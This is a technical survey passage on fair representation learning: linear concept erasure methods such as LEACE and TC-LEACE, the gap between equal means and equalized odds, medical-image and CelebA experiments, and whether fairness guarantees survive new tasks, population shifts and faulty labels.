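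FARE avoids density estimates by restricting Z to finitely many values. In tests by Luo and colleagues, it reliably kept the demographic-parity gap below the target. But its certificates were loose, and it often gave the same one for several different targets. Luo and colleagues suspect that having so few possible values limits what Z can express.

Their own framework, from October 2025, lets the user choose the largest acceptable gap and the confidence level. It works in four steps:

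1. It sets aside part of the training data, 10% in their experiments.
2. It uses the rest to train an encoder, and then an adversary that predicts the group from Z.
3. It measures the adversary's demographic-parity gap on the reserved data and calculates an upper confidence limit with a t-test.
4. If that limit is below the user's target, it releases the encoder. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. It doesn't try again on the same reserved data, because repeated attempts would eventually pass by luck.

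Luo and colleagues ran the framework 20 times at each setting on three datasets, with a confidence level of 90%. The gap stayed below the target in at least 90% of runs, and the framework returned an encoder in at least 90%. Twenty runs are few for checking a 90% confidence level, since a method that fails 13% of the time has about a 6% chance of not failing in 20 runs.

The bigger weakness is in the third step, where the proof assumes the best possible adversary but the framework uses a trained one. The t-test accounts for sampling error in the trained adversary's gap, but not for the possibility that training missed a better adversary. Elazar and Goldberg documented this failure, as did Cerrato and colleagues.

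To certify equalized odds, Luo and colleagues run a separate test for each label. They divide the permitted 10% failure probability between the two tests, and each test uses data from fewer people. With their data split, the reserved part of Adult would contain only about 100 high-earning women. If the adversary assigns about half of them to each group, the margin of error is roughly 14 points. Even a representation with no leakage would then typically fail the test at three of the four limits they used on Adult (4, 8, 12 and 16 points).

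## Do linear erasure methods give the guarantee?

Adversarial training leaves open whether a stronger probe could still predict the group, so some researchers have pursued the narrower, provable goal of preventing any linear model from predicting A. Linear erasure methods edit a finished representation without changing the encoder. The best of them have an exact guarantee, but it covers only the average of Z in each group, not the whole distribution of Z within each label.

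### Removing directions from a finished representation

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection. The method trains a linear classifier to predict A from a weighted sum w·Z, then deletes the component of Z in the direction w, which is the only part that affects the classifier's prediction. It repeats both steps on what remains of Z until no linear classifier predicts A better than always guessing the larger group.

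After 35 rounds of linear erasure on a set of word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network was still 85.0% accurate at the same task.

Each round also deletes a direction that may have been useful for something else. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, along the difference between the two group means, protects about as well against linear classifiers as the 35 rounds did. *LEACE* (2023) proves that equal mean representations across groups are necessary and sufficient for linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of A from Z achieves a lower expected convex loss than a constant guess.

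If every group has the same mean Z, a linear predictor's average score is also the same in every group, because it depends only on that mean. By Jensen's inequality, replacing each group's scores with their average never raises an expected convex loss, so a constant guess does at least as well as any linear predictor. Conversely, if the means differ, logistic regression can use the difference to beat a constant guess.

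The method that gives the paper its name, least-squares concept erasure, computes the erased representation Z′ in one step:

Z′ = Z − W⁺ P W (Z − E[Z]).

W rescales Z so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P projects onto the direction in which the rescaled group means differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. This edit changes Z the least, in mean squared distance, of all linear edits that equalize the group means.

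Suppose Z has two coordinates, S and S + G, where S is a useful signal and G is an unrelated group code, each −1 or 1. The group means differ only in the second coordinate. Projecting along that difference sets that coordinate to zero, leaving (S, 0). LEACE recovers G by subtracting the first coordinate from the second, then removes only G, leaving (S, S).

### Equal means are not equal error rates

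When a bank approves everyone whose linear score is above a cutoff, the mean score does not determine what share of people it approves. Suppose the score among repayers is normally distributed with mean 1 in both groups, but its standard deviation is 1 in group 0 and 2 in group 1. The means already match, so a linear eraser has nothing to remove. With a cutoff of 0, the bank approves 84% of repayers in group 0 and 69% in group 1. If it raises the cutoff to 2, the gap reverses, and it approves 16% in group 0 and 31% in group 1.

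The gap can be close to 100 percentage points. Suppose every repayer in group 0 scores 0, while 99% of repayers in group 1 score 1 and the other 1% score −99. Both means are 0, but a cutoff of 0.5 approves none of the repayers in group 0 and 99% of those in group 1. Logistic regression trained to predict the group from this score would give the score zero weight, because the few extreme scores cancel out the rest in the average. An auditor who relied on that regression would therefore pass the representation.

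*LEACE* also states that every linear classifier on an erased representation satisfies statistical parity, another name for demographic parity. But its appendix defines statistical parity as equal average outputs, and equal average scores don't guarantee equal approval rates once a cutoff is applied. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues say that their notion of fairness does not in general correspond to equalized odds or equal opportunity, although they found that it correlates with them.

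Experiments on the biographies dataset show both that correlation and its limits. Nullspace projection on BERT representations reduced the typical gap in true positive rates between men and women from 0.184 to 0.095, while accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. LEACE reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the profession classifier to the erased representations. The 0.158 figure is the relevant one for a bank that trains its own classifier on representations it has bought.

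If unequal spread is part of the problem, matching the spread should help. In *Representation Surgery* (2024), matching the groups' means and covariances left a smaller gap than matching only their means in all three reported comparisons on the same biographies (0.093 against 0.141, 0.070 against 0.094, and 0.085 against 0.139), but lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 1.4 points. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) reports another method that in many cases leaves smaller gaps than either LEACE or mean-and-covariance matching.

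For normal distributions, matching means and covariances within each label would be enough, because those two quantities determine a normal distribution. For other distributions, it may not be. Suppose group 0's repayers score −1 or 1 with equal probability, while group 1's score 0 three quarters of the time and −2 or 2 an eighth of the time each. Both groups have mean 0 and variance 1, but a cutoff of 0.5 approves 50% of group 0's repayers and 12.5% of group 1's. *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (2023), which offers methods for matching means alone or both means and covariances, cites other researchers' argument that even matching both may be too weak a constraint.

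### What a later linear classifier can reveal

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) studies a linear classifier trained for another task on a guarded representation. The results depend on how many labels the classifier can output.

Linear erasure methods can bound the leakage when the classifier has two outputs. Suppose the groups are equally large and no linear rule with a cutoff guesses the group with accuracy above 50% + ε. A bank's yes/no linear classifier is such a rule, so its approval rates can differ between the groups by at most 2ε. (The published bound is 4ε because it adds the difference in refusals.) The result concerns demographic parity, but the same argument applied only to repayers bounds the gap in true positive rates.

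The premise requires more than equal means. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 2, if the groups are the same size, guessing group 0 for repayers who score above 0 and group 1 for the rest is right 57.5% of the time. So ε is at least 7.5 points, which matches the 15-point gap, even though the score would meet LEACE's criterion for linear guardedness.

With more than two outputs, the bound fails. Consider people who are all surgeons, and place them at the corners of a square:

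| | Representations of surgeons |
|---|---|
| Men | (1, 1) and (−1, −1), half at each |
| Women | (1, −1) and (−1, 1), half at each |

Men and women both have mean (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. A yes/no linear classifier can still select half of the men and none of the women by cutting off one corner. A classifier with four possible occupations computes a linear score for each and then picks the highest, which is a nonlinear step. It can therefore assign each corner its own occupation, for example "surgeon" and "dentist" to the men's corners and "nurse" and "teacher" to the women's. The predicted occupation then reveals the person's gender with certainty.

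The contrast is sharper with more corners. If 20 equally common points around a circle alternate between men and women, any straight line cuts off a run of neighbours in which the numbers of men's and women's points differ by at most one. No yes/no linear classifier can therefore have a gap above 10 percentage points, but a linear classifier with 20 labels can give every point its own label and reveal everyone's gender.

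Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell looked for this effect in BERT representations of biographies after using a linear eraser to remove gender. For 15 pairs of professions, ordinary yes/no classifiers revealed little about gender, and classifiers built to reveal it revealed somewhat more. With four to eight labels, classifiers built to reveal gender recovered it almost completely. Those classifiers did not predict professions, so the result shows that a hostile user could recover gender, but not that a typical user would.

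### Erasing the group everywhere can reveal it within a label

LEACE equalizes the means of whole groups, with repayers and defaulters pooled. The conflict between marginal and class-conditional independence has a linear counterpart, which He and colleagues derive from the covariance between Z and A. Let q be the share of people with Y = 1, μ_y the mean of Z among people with label y, ρ_y the share of those people who belong to group 1, and c_y the covariance between Z and A among them. Then

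Cov(Z, A) = (1 − q) c₀ + q c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

The first two terms are the linear signal about the group within each label. The last term arises only because Z predicts Y and Y is associated with A. A global eraser such as LEACE makes the left side zero. If A and Y are associated and the erased representation still has different means for repayers and defaulters, the last term is not zero, so c₀ and c₁ cannot both be zero. The eraser must therefore either leave a linear signal about the group within at least one label or destroy the linear signal about repayment.

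This can make a fair classifier unfair. Suppose two equally large groups of borrowers have repayment rates of 60% and 30%, and Z contains a group code G and a score S. In both groups, S averages 1 for repayers and 0 for defaulters, with a standard deviation of 0.5 around each average. If S is normally distributed around each average, a bank that ignores G and approves everyone with S above 0.5 has a true positive rate of 84% and a false positive rate of 16% in each group.

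The mean of S is 0.6 in group 0 and 0.3 in group 1. LEACE removes this difference by subtracting 0.15 from every score in group 0 and adding 0.15 to every score in group 1. With the same cutoff, the true positive rate becomes 76% in group 0 and 90% in group 1, and the false positive rate becomes 10% and 24%, so equalized odds no longer holds.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proposes SPLINCE, a more careful global eraser that equalizes the group means while keeping the covariance between Z and Y unchanged. This keeps the last term of the formula away from zero by design, so when A and Y are associated, SPLINCE must leave a linear signal within a label.

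The data owner's choice between the two erasers, LEACE and SPLINCE, also makes no difference to many users. Holstege and colleagues prove that if two erasers remove the same directions, a linear classifier retrained without regularization makes the same predictions on either output. But with regularization, which penalizes large weights, SPLINCE gave better accuracy than LEACE on biographies when gender and profession were strongly correlated.

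### An eraser that uses the label

The remedy is to remove c₀ and c₁ and keep the last term. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues did something similar in their biography experiments. In each round they trained the gender classifier only on members of one randomly chosen profession, so they deleted the directions that revealed gender within professions.

*Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) instead fits a separate LEACE projection for each label and refits the projections every five epochs while the encoder trains. Without refitting, the encoder could move the private information into directions that an old projection misses. But choosing the projection for a new person requires knowing their label, and a bank does not know a new applicant's label.

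The eraser of He and colleagues, Task-Conditional LEACE or TC-LEACE, avoids this by applying one map to everyone:

Z′ = Z − W⁺ P_C W (Z − E[Z]).

TC-LEACE differs from LEACE only in that P_C projects onto the directions of c₀ and c₁ after rescaling, so with two groups and two labels it removes at most two directions. The map can be applied without A or Y, but fitting it requires examples with both. In the example with S and G, TC-LEACE leaves S unchanged and replaces G with a linear function of S, and the bank's error rates stay equal.

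What TC-LEACE promises in general is that every linear score has the same mean in both groups among people with the same label:

E[w·Z′ + b | A = 0, Y = y] = E[w·Z′ + b | A = 1, Y = y], for y = 0 and y = 1.

Linear erasure within each label gives both groups the same mean representation, exactly on the data used to fit the eraser and approximately on new data. Class-conditional independence implies equal means, but equal means don't guarantee equalized odds. For example, if repayers' scores are normally distributed with the same mean in both groups but standard deviations of 1 and 2, a threshold one unit below the mean gives true positive rates of 84% and 69%. Equal means would be enough for a linear classifier if, within each label, its scores were normally distributed with the same variance in both groups, but they guarantee nothing for a nonlinear classifier.

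### Chest radiographs

He and colleagues tested the erasers on 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The label Y is whether the image shows a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute A is whether it shows a chest tube, a common treatment for one. Of the images with a tube, 88% show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. In this privacy setting, a hospital wants to share representations that help detect the condition without revealing who has been treated.

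The table gives the AUROC of attackers that tried to detect the tube from the representations of an encoder trained on chest radiographs. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. Neural networks were among the candidates for best attacker.

| | Raw | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, within labels, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within labels, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
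| Tube, ignoring the label | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Pneumothorax, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE lowered the linear model's AUROC for pneumothorax by 0.176, while TC-LEACE lowered it by only 0.042. Both leaked about the same amount of information about the sensitive attribute within labels. LEACE therefore reduced performance more without adding protection of the kind that matters for equalized odds.

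An audit that ignored the label would have ranked the two erasers wrongly, since it gives TC-LEACE the higher leakage (0.857 against 0.804 for LEACE). It would also have passed LEACE, even though the LEACE representation clearly reveals more about the tube within labels, because 0.804 is below the AUROC of 0.886 that the diagnosis alone gives for detecting the tube.

Neither eraser stopped nonlinear attackers from predicting the sensitive attribute. A within-label AUROC of 0.767 implies, by the relation between AUROC and total variation distance, that some classifier has an equalized odds gap of at least 32 percentage points for at least one label.

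The linear attacker also did better than chance after TC-LEACE, mainly because the erasers had to generalize to new patients. Only about 100 of the fitting images showed a tube without a pneumothorax, very few for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the representations to be released, the linear attacker's AUROC after TC-LEACE was 0.502 among images without a pneumothorax and 0.483 among those with one. After LEACE, it was still 0.564 and 0.530, reflecting the leftover signal the formula predicts.

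The study measures leakage and ranking but doesn't report error rates by group. However, one of its results implies a gap in true positive rates. AUROC equals the true positive rate averaged over cutoffs placed at the scores of the negative cases. With images that show neither a pneumothorax nor a tube as the negatives, the linear model's average true positive rates were as follows:

| Images with a pneumothorax | Raw | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
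|---|---|---|---|
| With a tube | 95% | 61% | 89% |
| Without a tube | 89% | 81% | 85% |

On the raw representation, the model was somewhat better at detecting treated cases, presumably because it used the tube as a clue. LEACE reversed the gap and widened it from 6 points to 19, much as it shifted the scores in the example with S and G. TC-LEACE narrowed the gap to about 3 points.

Another eraser did even worse. It regresses the representations on A and subtracts the predictions, which shifts each group by its own mean. A neural network's within-label AUROC for the tube rose from 0.877 on the raw representations to 0.944 on the erased ones, so erasure made treatment easier to predict given the diagnosis.

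Two other encoders gave similar results. With each, TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the loss that LEACE caused to the linear model. Its within-label leakage was higher than LEACE's by 0.025 and 0.023, both below the 0.0785 margin that He and colleagues had set based on the noise in their attack.

### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

One pair of attributes in one hospital is limited evidence, so He and colleagues also tested four general-purpose image encoders on CelebA, which contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities with labels such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses". They chose 100 pairs of attributes in advance, with one attribute as Y and the other as A, and kept the 85 pairs that had enough images for every combination of Y and A values. In most pairs, the two attributes were only weakly associated.

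On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe for A scored exactly 0.5 for every pair and encoder, as the theory requires. On new images, the best attackers had an average within-label AUROC of 0.860 to 0.900, depending on the encoder. LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the raw representations' within-label leakage, measured as AUROC above chance. TC-LEACE lowered the AUROC by only a further 0.004 to 0.009.

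He and colleagues had also predicted that TC-LEACE would preserve more of the linear model's performance than LEACE when the model compares a positive image from one group with a negative image from the other. Equalizing the group means should do the most harm to these comparisons. The average performance loss on them was 0.011 to 0.014 with LEACE and 0.004 to 0.007 with TC-LEACE. After correction for the number of tests, however, the p-values were between 0.056 and 0.109, above the 0.05 threshold set in advance, so the hypothesis failed.

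The results varied with the strength of the association between A and Y, in a way that fits the theory. In the third of pairs with the strongest association, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss. In the weakest third, it did worse than LEACE by less than 0.001. When A and Y are almost unrelated, LEACE should do little damage to the signal about Y, while TC-LEACE may remove two directions where LEACE removes one.

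## Does the guarantee survive a new task, a new population or faulty labels?

A representation's class-conditional independence is specific to one label, one population and one set of records. If a credit bureau sells representations, its customers may use them to predict something other than repayment or to assess a different population of applicants, and the bureau's own records may contain mistakes. An audit of Z against the bureau's original data would still find perfect independence in all of these cases, because the encoder hasn't changed.

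### A perfect representation for one task can fail on another

Suppose the bureau's encoder outputs Z = Y, where Y is 1 for everyone who would repay a loan and 0 for everyone else. People with the same Y have the same Z, so Z is independent of A given Y. No bank can use Z to violate equalized odds for repayment.

A letting agency buys the same representation to predict a new label Y′, whether an applicant would pay rent on time. Among applicants who would pay on time, 90% of group 0 would also repay a loan, but only 50% of group 1. If the agency uses Z in the most obvious way and accepts everyone with Z = 1, its true positive rates are 90% for group 0 and 50% for group 1, a gap of 40 points, even though it isn't trying to discriminate.

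The usual tests would not reveal the problem. Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* that most researchers judge a representation mainly on the task the encoder was trained on. On that task, a representation that contains only a yes/no prediction of the original label does as well as a richer one.

### When fairness carries over

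Equalized odds for Y′ follows if two conditions hold together:

- Z is independent of A given Y and Y′ together.
- Y is independent of A given Y′.

To see why, take people who share a value of Y′ and split them by Y:

P(Z ∈ E | A = a, Y′ = y′) = Σ_y P(Z ∈ E | A = a, Y = y, Y′ = y′) × P(Y = y | A = a, Y′ = y′).

Under these conditions neither factor on the right depends on the group, so the left side doesn't either. Z is then independent of A given Y′, and the original proof applies to the new task.

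The flawless Z = Y always meets the condition on Z, because Z cannot vary once Y is fixed. The letting agency's problem is that the two labels are related differently in the two groups. If that is the only problem, there is a simple formula for the gap. Let p_a be the share of reliable tenants in group a who would repay a loan. Among reliable tenants, let r₁ be the share of repayers whom the agency accepts and r₀ the share of defaulters. Then

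gap in true positive rates = |p₀ − p₁| × |r₁ − r₀|.

With Z = Y, the gap is 0.40 × 1 = 40 points. With a noisy Z that equals 1 for 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters, regardless of their rent habits, the gap is 0.40 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 24 points.

The condition on Z can also fail by itself. Suppose group A, repayment Y and tenant reliability Y′ are independent fair coin flips, and Z has two coordinates: Y, and the exclusive-or of A and Y′. Among people with the same Y, the exclusive-or is 1 for half of each group, so Z guarantees equalized odds for repayment. But if an agency accepts tenants whose exclusive-or is 1, it accepts every reliable tenant and no unreliable one in group 0, and does the reverse in group 1. An adversary that receives only Z and Y would not detect this, because it can't predict A better than chance.

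An owner who has records of Y′ can test whether Z is independent of A given Y′. The two conditions are more useful for judging tasks that nobody has labelled yet.

### Can one representation serve two tasks?

Lechner and Ben-David (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of Multi-Task Fair Representations*, prove that a representation cannot guarantee equalized odds for two tasks and also allow a perfect classifier for each. Their theorem assumes that:

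- each label is a yes/no function of the input, and so is group membership;
- both tasks concern the same population, which contains members of both groups;
- the two labels agree for some people and differ for others;
- the groups' base rates differ for at least one of the tasks.

The proof uses each task's label as a classifier for the other task. If Z allows a perfect classifier for each task, Y and Y′ are both functions of Z. The guarantee for rent then requires Y to satisfy equalized odds as a prediction of Y′, and the guarantee for loans requires the same of Y′ as a prediction of Y.

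Within a group, let n₁₁ be the share of people with Y = 1 and Y′ = 1, n₁₀ the share with Y = 1 and Y′ = 0, and so on. Equalized odds for Y′ as a prediction of Y means that the ratios n₁₁ : n₁₀ and n₀₁ : n₀₀ are the same in both groups. Equalized odds for Y as a prediction of Y′ does the same for n₁₁ : n₀₁ and n₁₀ : n₀₀. All four shares are then in the same proportions in both groups, and since they sum to 1, they are equal. So the base rates are equal for both tasks, which contradicts the last assumption. (The argument needs a few extra steps if some combination of labels never occurs.)

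The requirement of perfect accuracy is essential. The next table adds rent payments to the earlier example with base rates of 60% and 30%.

| | Would pay both | Loan only | Rent only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, all | 500 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Group 0, Z = 1 | 430 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Group 1, all | 200 | 100 | 100 | 600 |
| Group 1, Z = 1 | 190 | 50 | 50 | 90 |

In both groups, Z equals 1 for 80% of the people who would repay a loan and 20% of those who wouldn't. The percentages are the same for people who would and wouldn't pay their rent. This representation guarantees equalized odds for both tasks and is moderately useful for each.

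Such cases are possible only within limits. A classifier's selection gap is the same whichever label we use to judge its errors. If the classifier satisfies equalized odds for both labels, the earlier formula for the selection gap gives

(π₀ − π₁)(TPR − FPR) = (π′₀ − π′₁)(TPR′ − FPR′),

where the primes refer to rent. In the table both base-rate gaps are 30 points, so the classifier can be equally informative about both labels. If the gap for rent were only 10 points, TPR − FPR for loans could be at most one third, however good the encoder. If the groups had equal base rates for rent, it would have to be zero, and Z would be useless for predicting repayment. Unlike the theorem, this argument doesn't require perfect accuracy or labels that follow exactly from the input.

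Many papers nevertheless report fair representations that work. Lechner and colleagues explain that in most of these papers, the designer has access to the distribution used to test fairness. For equalized odds, the designer also has that task's labels, whereas a bureau that sells to unknown customers has neither the distribution nor the labels.

### What transfer experiments found

Madras and colleagues tested transfer on the insurance claims and medical records of more than 60,000 patients. The original label was whether a patient's Charlson index, which estimates the risk of death over the next several years, was above zero. The sensitive attribute was age, split at 70. They trained an encoder against an adversary that received the label, and also trained the encoder to preserve enough information to reconstruct the input. They explain that without the reconstruction goal, adversarial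 training would remove everything irrelevant to the original label. They then froze the encoder and trained ordinary classifiers to predict ten kinds of insurance claim.

They measured the equalized-odds gap, again as the sum of the two differences in error rates. The adversarial representation had a smaller gap than the raw data and three other transferred representations on seven of the ten tasks. The paper reports an average improvement over raw data of about 20%, though its task-by-task figures imply about 40%. One of the other representations came from a network with a fairness penalty on its original predictions, and on average it transferred no more fairly than one from a network without the penalty.

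Pouget and colleagues later measured how often four of these claim labels agree with a Charlson label in the same collection of records. The table combines their figures with the gaps from the transfer experiment.

| Claim code | Agreement with Charlson label | Gap, raw data | Gap, adversarial representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| METAB3 | 70% | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| NEUMENT | 63% | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| ARTHSPIN | 62% | 0.28 | 0.19 |
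| MSC2A3 | 50% | 0.36 | 0.28 |

The label most similar to the original had the largest remaining gap and the smallest improvement. Four tasks are too few to establish a pattern, and the two studies defined age and the Charlson label slightly differently. But the result is consistent with the conditions for transfer. Those conditions depend on whether the labels are related in the same way in both groups, not on how often the labels agree.

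Pouget and colleagues built a benchmark, TransFair, from these medical records and a census survey of Californians. For each dataset, they trained five methods on one label and tested them on four others. The methods did reasonably well on labels closely related to the training label and worse on weakly related ones. On the medical records, some representations meant to be fair led to larger gaps than a classifier trained on the raw data without any fairness method.

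However, TransFair measures only demographic parity, which does not involve the label, so an exactly marginally independent representation would satisfy it on every task in the same population. These failures therefore show that the representations already contained information about the group that the original task had not exposed, but they don't show how well equalized odds transfers. Pouget and colleagues also found that adding a reconstruction goal to FARE improved its results on weakly related labels but worsened them on closely related ones.

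### A change in base rates does no harm

Repayment may become less common in one group while the task stays the same. The guarantee still holds if repayers and defaulters in each group have the same distribution of features as before, meaning that P(X | Y, A) is unchanged.

1. The frozen encoder computes Z from X, so if P(X | Y, A) is unchanged, P(Z | Y, A) is unchanged too.
2. In the old population, P(Z | Y, A) was the same in every group for each label.
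3. It is therefore the same in every group in the new population as well.

The proof doesn't use the base rates or the relative sizes of the groups, so the guarantee holds however these change. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove this for classifiers in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, and Parikh and colleagues prove it for representations and report a supporting experiment.

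In the earlier example, Z equals 1 for 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters. If group 1's base rate falls from 30% to 10%, a bank that approves everyone with Z = 1 still has true and false positive rates of 80% and 20% in both groups. But it now approves 26% of group 1 instead of 38%, and only 31% of those borrowers repay, down from 63%. A bank that needs a 70% chance of repayment would now refuse everyone, because only 68% of all applicants with Z = 1 would repay. Refusing everyone also satisfies equalized odds, since the guarantee covers any classifier the bank bases on Z.

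Demographic parity is much more fragile. Recall the lender that approved 45% of each group, with true positive rates of 75% and 100% and false positive rates of 0% and 21.4%. If both base rates halve, to 30% and 15%, and these error rates stay the same, the lender approves 22.5% of group 0 and 33.2% of group 1. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a classifier can satisfy parity both before and after a change in base rates only if it is uninformative or if

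(change in π₀) × (TPR₀ − FPR₀) = (change in π₁) × (TPR₁ − FPR₁).

They also remark that parity is safe when both base rates change by the same factor, but the lender is a counterexample.

If only the base rates have changed, error rates stay the same, so a bank can estimate its current error rates from old labelled data without waiting years to see who repays. The bank can also partly check whether only the base rates have changed. In the example, any mixture of repayers and defaulters has Z = 1 for between 20% and 80% of people. If Z equals 1 for 85% of a group's applicants, something other than the base rate must have changed. A share within that range doesn't confirm the assumption, because other changes could produce it too.

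### A change among people with the same label can break it

Suppose Z equals 1 for 90% of salaried repayers and 50% of self-employed repayers. In both groups, three quarters of repayers are salaried, so Z equals 1 for 80% of each group's repayers. The bank then opens a branch in an area where only a quarter of group 1's repayers are salaried. For them the share with Z = 1 falls to

0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 50% = 60%,

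while group 0's stays at 80%. The bank now has a 20-point gap in true positive rates, although the encoder treats each kind of worker exactly as before. If group 0's mix had changed in the same way, both rates would be 60% and equalized odds would still hold.

By the triangle inequality, the new total variation distance between the groups within a label is at most the old distance plus the distances that the two groups' distributions have moved. In this example the limit is 0 + 0 + 0.20 = 0.20, and the bank's gap reaches it.

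No guarantee is possible if the population can change arbitrarily. Lechner and Ben-David prove this for a fixed rule that assigns labels to inputs. If a representation allows a non-constant classifier other than the label or its exact opposite, some population makes that classifier severely unfair. In the typical construction, half the population are repayers from one group whom the classifier refuses, and the other half are repayers from the other group whom it approves. They concede that such a population is very unlikely in practice, but they expect almost any shift in who applies to have some effect. The theorem does not cover the flawless Z = Y, which allows no other non-constant classifiers. They prove a similar result for demographic parity that covers every non-constant representation.

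An encoder's correction can also cause unfairness. Suppose a hospital examines group 1 with an older scanner, which lowers a disease score by 1. Among patients with the disease, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and average 2 in group 0 and 1 in group 1. An encoder can make the groups match by adding 1 to every score in group 1, and a cutoff of 2 then detects half the cases in each group. At another hospital that uses the newer scanner for everyone, the encoder still adds 1, so the cutoff detects 50% of cases in group 0 and 84% in group 1. An encoder that achieved independence by ignoring whatever the scanner distorts wouldn't have this problem.

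*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways medical data can differ between groups. A disease may be more common in one group (prevalence), look different (presentation), or be labeled differently by doctors (annotation). Class-conditional independence allows differences in prevalence but requires removing differences in presentation, which may not exist at the next hospital. Differences in annotation corrupt the label it conditions on.

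Jones and colleagues created each kind of difference artificially in five collections of medical images. In one group, they removed half the positive cases, blurred half of them, or relabelled half of them as negative. They trained models on the altered data in 660 runs and tested them on unaltered data. Compared with ordinary training, an adversarial method aimed at marginal independence improved accuracy for the affected group only when the difference was in presentation and the group was easy to identify from the images. When the group was hard to identify, the method reduced accuracy for both groups. The class-conditional method of Zhao and colleagues showed the same trends.

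These tests measured accuracy within each group, so they don't show whether the error rates matched. They do suggest that enforcing independence in biased data doesn't reliably produce a model that works well in unbiased data. Jones and colleagues also prove that when training and test data have the same distribution, a representation can't both remove group information that ordinary training would use and keep everything relevant to the label. That proof concerns marginal independence and doesn't extend to independence given the label. When X determines Y, for example, the representation Z = Y is independent of the group given the label and keeps everything relevant to the label.

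### The direction of causation

Whether P(X | Y, A) is likely to stay fixed depends partly on whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. A disease causes the signs that appear on an X-ray. If exposure to pollution makes the disease more common in one group, the signs of the disease needn't change, and the result for base rates applies. In lending, features such as income and employment partly cause repayment. If a recession cuts incomes in one group, repayment falls as a result, and the range of incomes among repayers may change too. Asiaee and Aryan list credit risk among the settings where their assumption is plausible, but they add that it fits best when changes come from baseline risk or exposure, which often isn't the case in lending.

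Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, use causal direction to determine which kind of independence to aim for. They want a prediction that would stay the same if the person's A had been different and everything A doesn't affect were held fixed. Nobody can observe the same person with a different A, so they derive the properties such a predictor must have in ordinary data.

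| How the data arise | What the predictor must satisfy |
|---|---|
| The label causes the features | Independence from A given Y |
| The features cause the label, and an unmeasured factor influences both A and Y | Independence from A |
| The features cause the label, and people enter the sample depending on A and Y | Independence from A given Y |

The middle row assumes that entry into the sample doesn't depend on A and Y. The last row assumes that no unmeasured factor influences both A and Y, and that the features influenced by A add nothing to the prediction of Y once we know A and the remaining features.

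Class-conditional independence is the natural target for diagnosing disease from an X-ray. For lending, the right kind of independence depends on why group and repayment are associated in the data. Enforcing the wrong kind may not produce the intended invariance or may discard more information than necessary.

Even the right kind of independence is necessary but not sufficient for each person's decision to stay the same if their group were changed. A bank could approve 80% of repayers in each group but use different criteria for each, so that many people would get a different decision if they belonged to the other group. Veitch and colleagues also leave open whether this counterfactual standard is the right ethical basis for choosing between demographic parity and equalized odds.

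The advantage of their approach in new populations is in accuracy. If the label causes the features, then among predictors that meet the counterfactual standard, the one with the lowest expected loss in the training population also has the lowest in any population with the same causal structure and the same overall share of positive labels, even if the non-causal association between A and Y changes. If the features cause the label, the result needs further assumptions.

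### Wrong labels

Suppose a hospital has 200 patients in each of two groups, and 100 in each group have a disease. The doctors recorded all 100 cases in group 0 but missed 40 in group 1.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, recorded as ill | 100 | 60 |
| Ill, recorded as healthy | 0 | 40 |
| Healthy, recorded as healthy | 100 | 100 |

Suppose the records are accurate for group 0 but list 40 of the 100 ill patients in group 1 as healthy. A classifier that flags 80% of the patients recorded as ill and 20% of those recorded as healthy, in both groups, satisfies equalized odds with respect to the records. If it flags the missed patients at the same 20% rate as others recorded as healthy, it flags 48 of the 60 recorded cases in group 1 and 8 of the 40 missed ones. Its actual true positive rate is then 56% in group 1, compared with 80% in group 0.

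The assumption about the missed patients affects the size of the gap but not its existence. The classifier flags 28 of the 140 people in group 1 whom the records list as healthy. The true positive rate is 48% if none of those 28 is ill and 76% if all of them are, both below 80%. An audit of the records cannot detect the gap, because the records show none. An auditor would need a sample of patients from both groups whose true condition has been verified.

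Faulty labels can also make a classifier that satisfies equalized odds appear to violate it. Suppose another classifier flags 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy patients in both groups. In group 1, it flags 32 of the 40 missed patients and 20 of the 100 healthy ones. Its false positive rate calculated from the records would therefore be 52 out of 140, or 37%, compared with 20% in group 0. An auditor using those records would reject this classifier, and training against an adversary that receives the recorded labels would push the encoder away from it.

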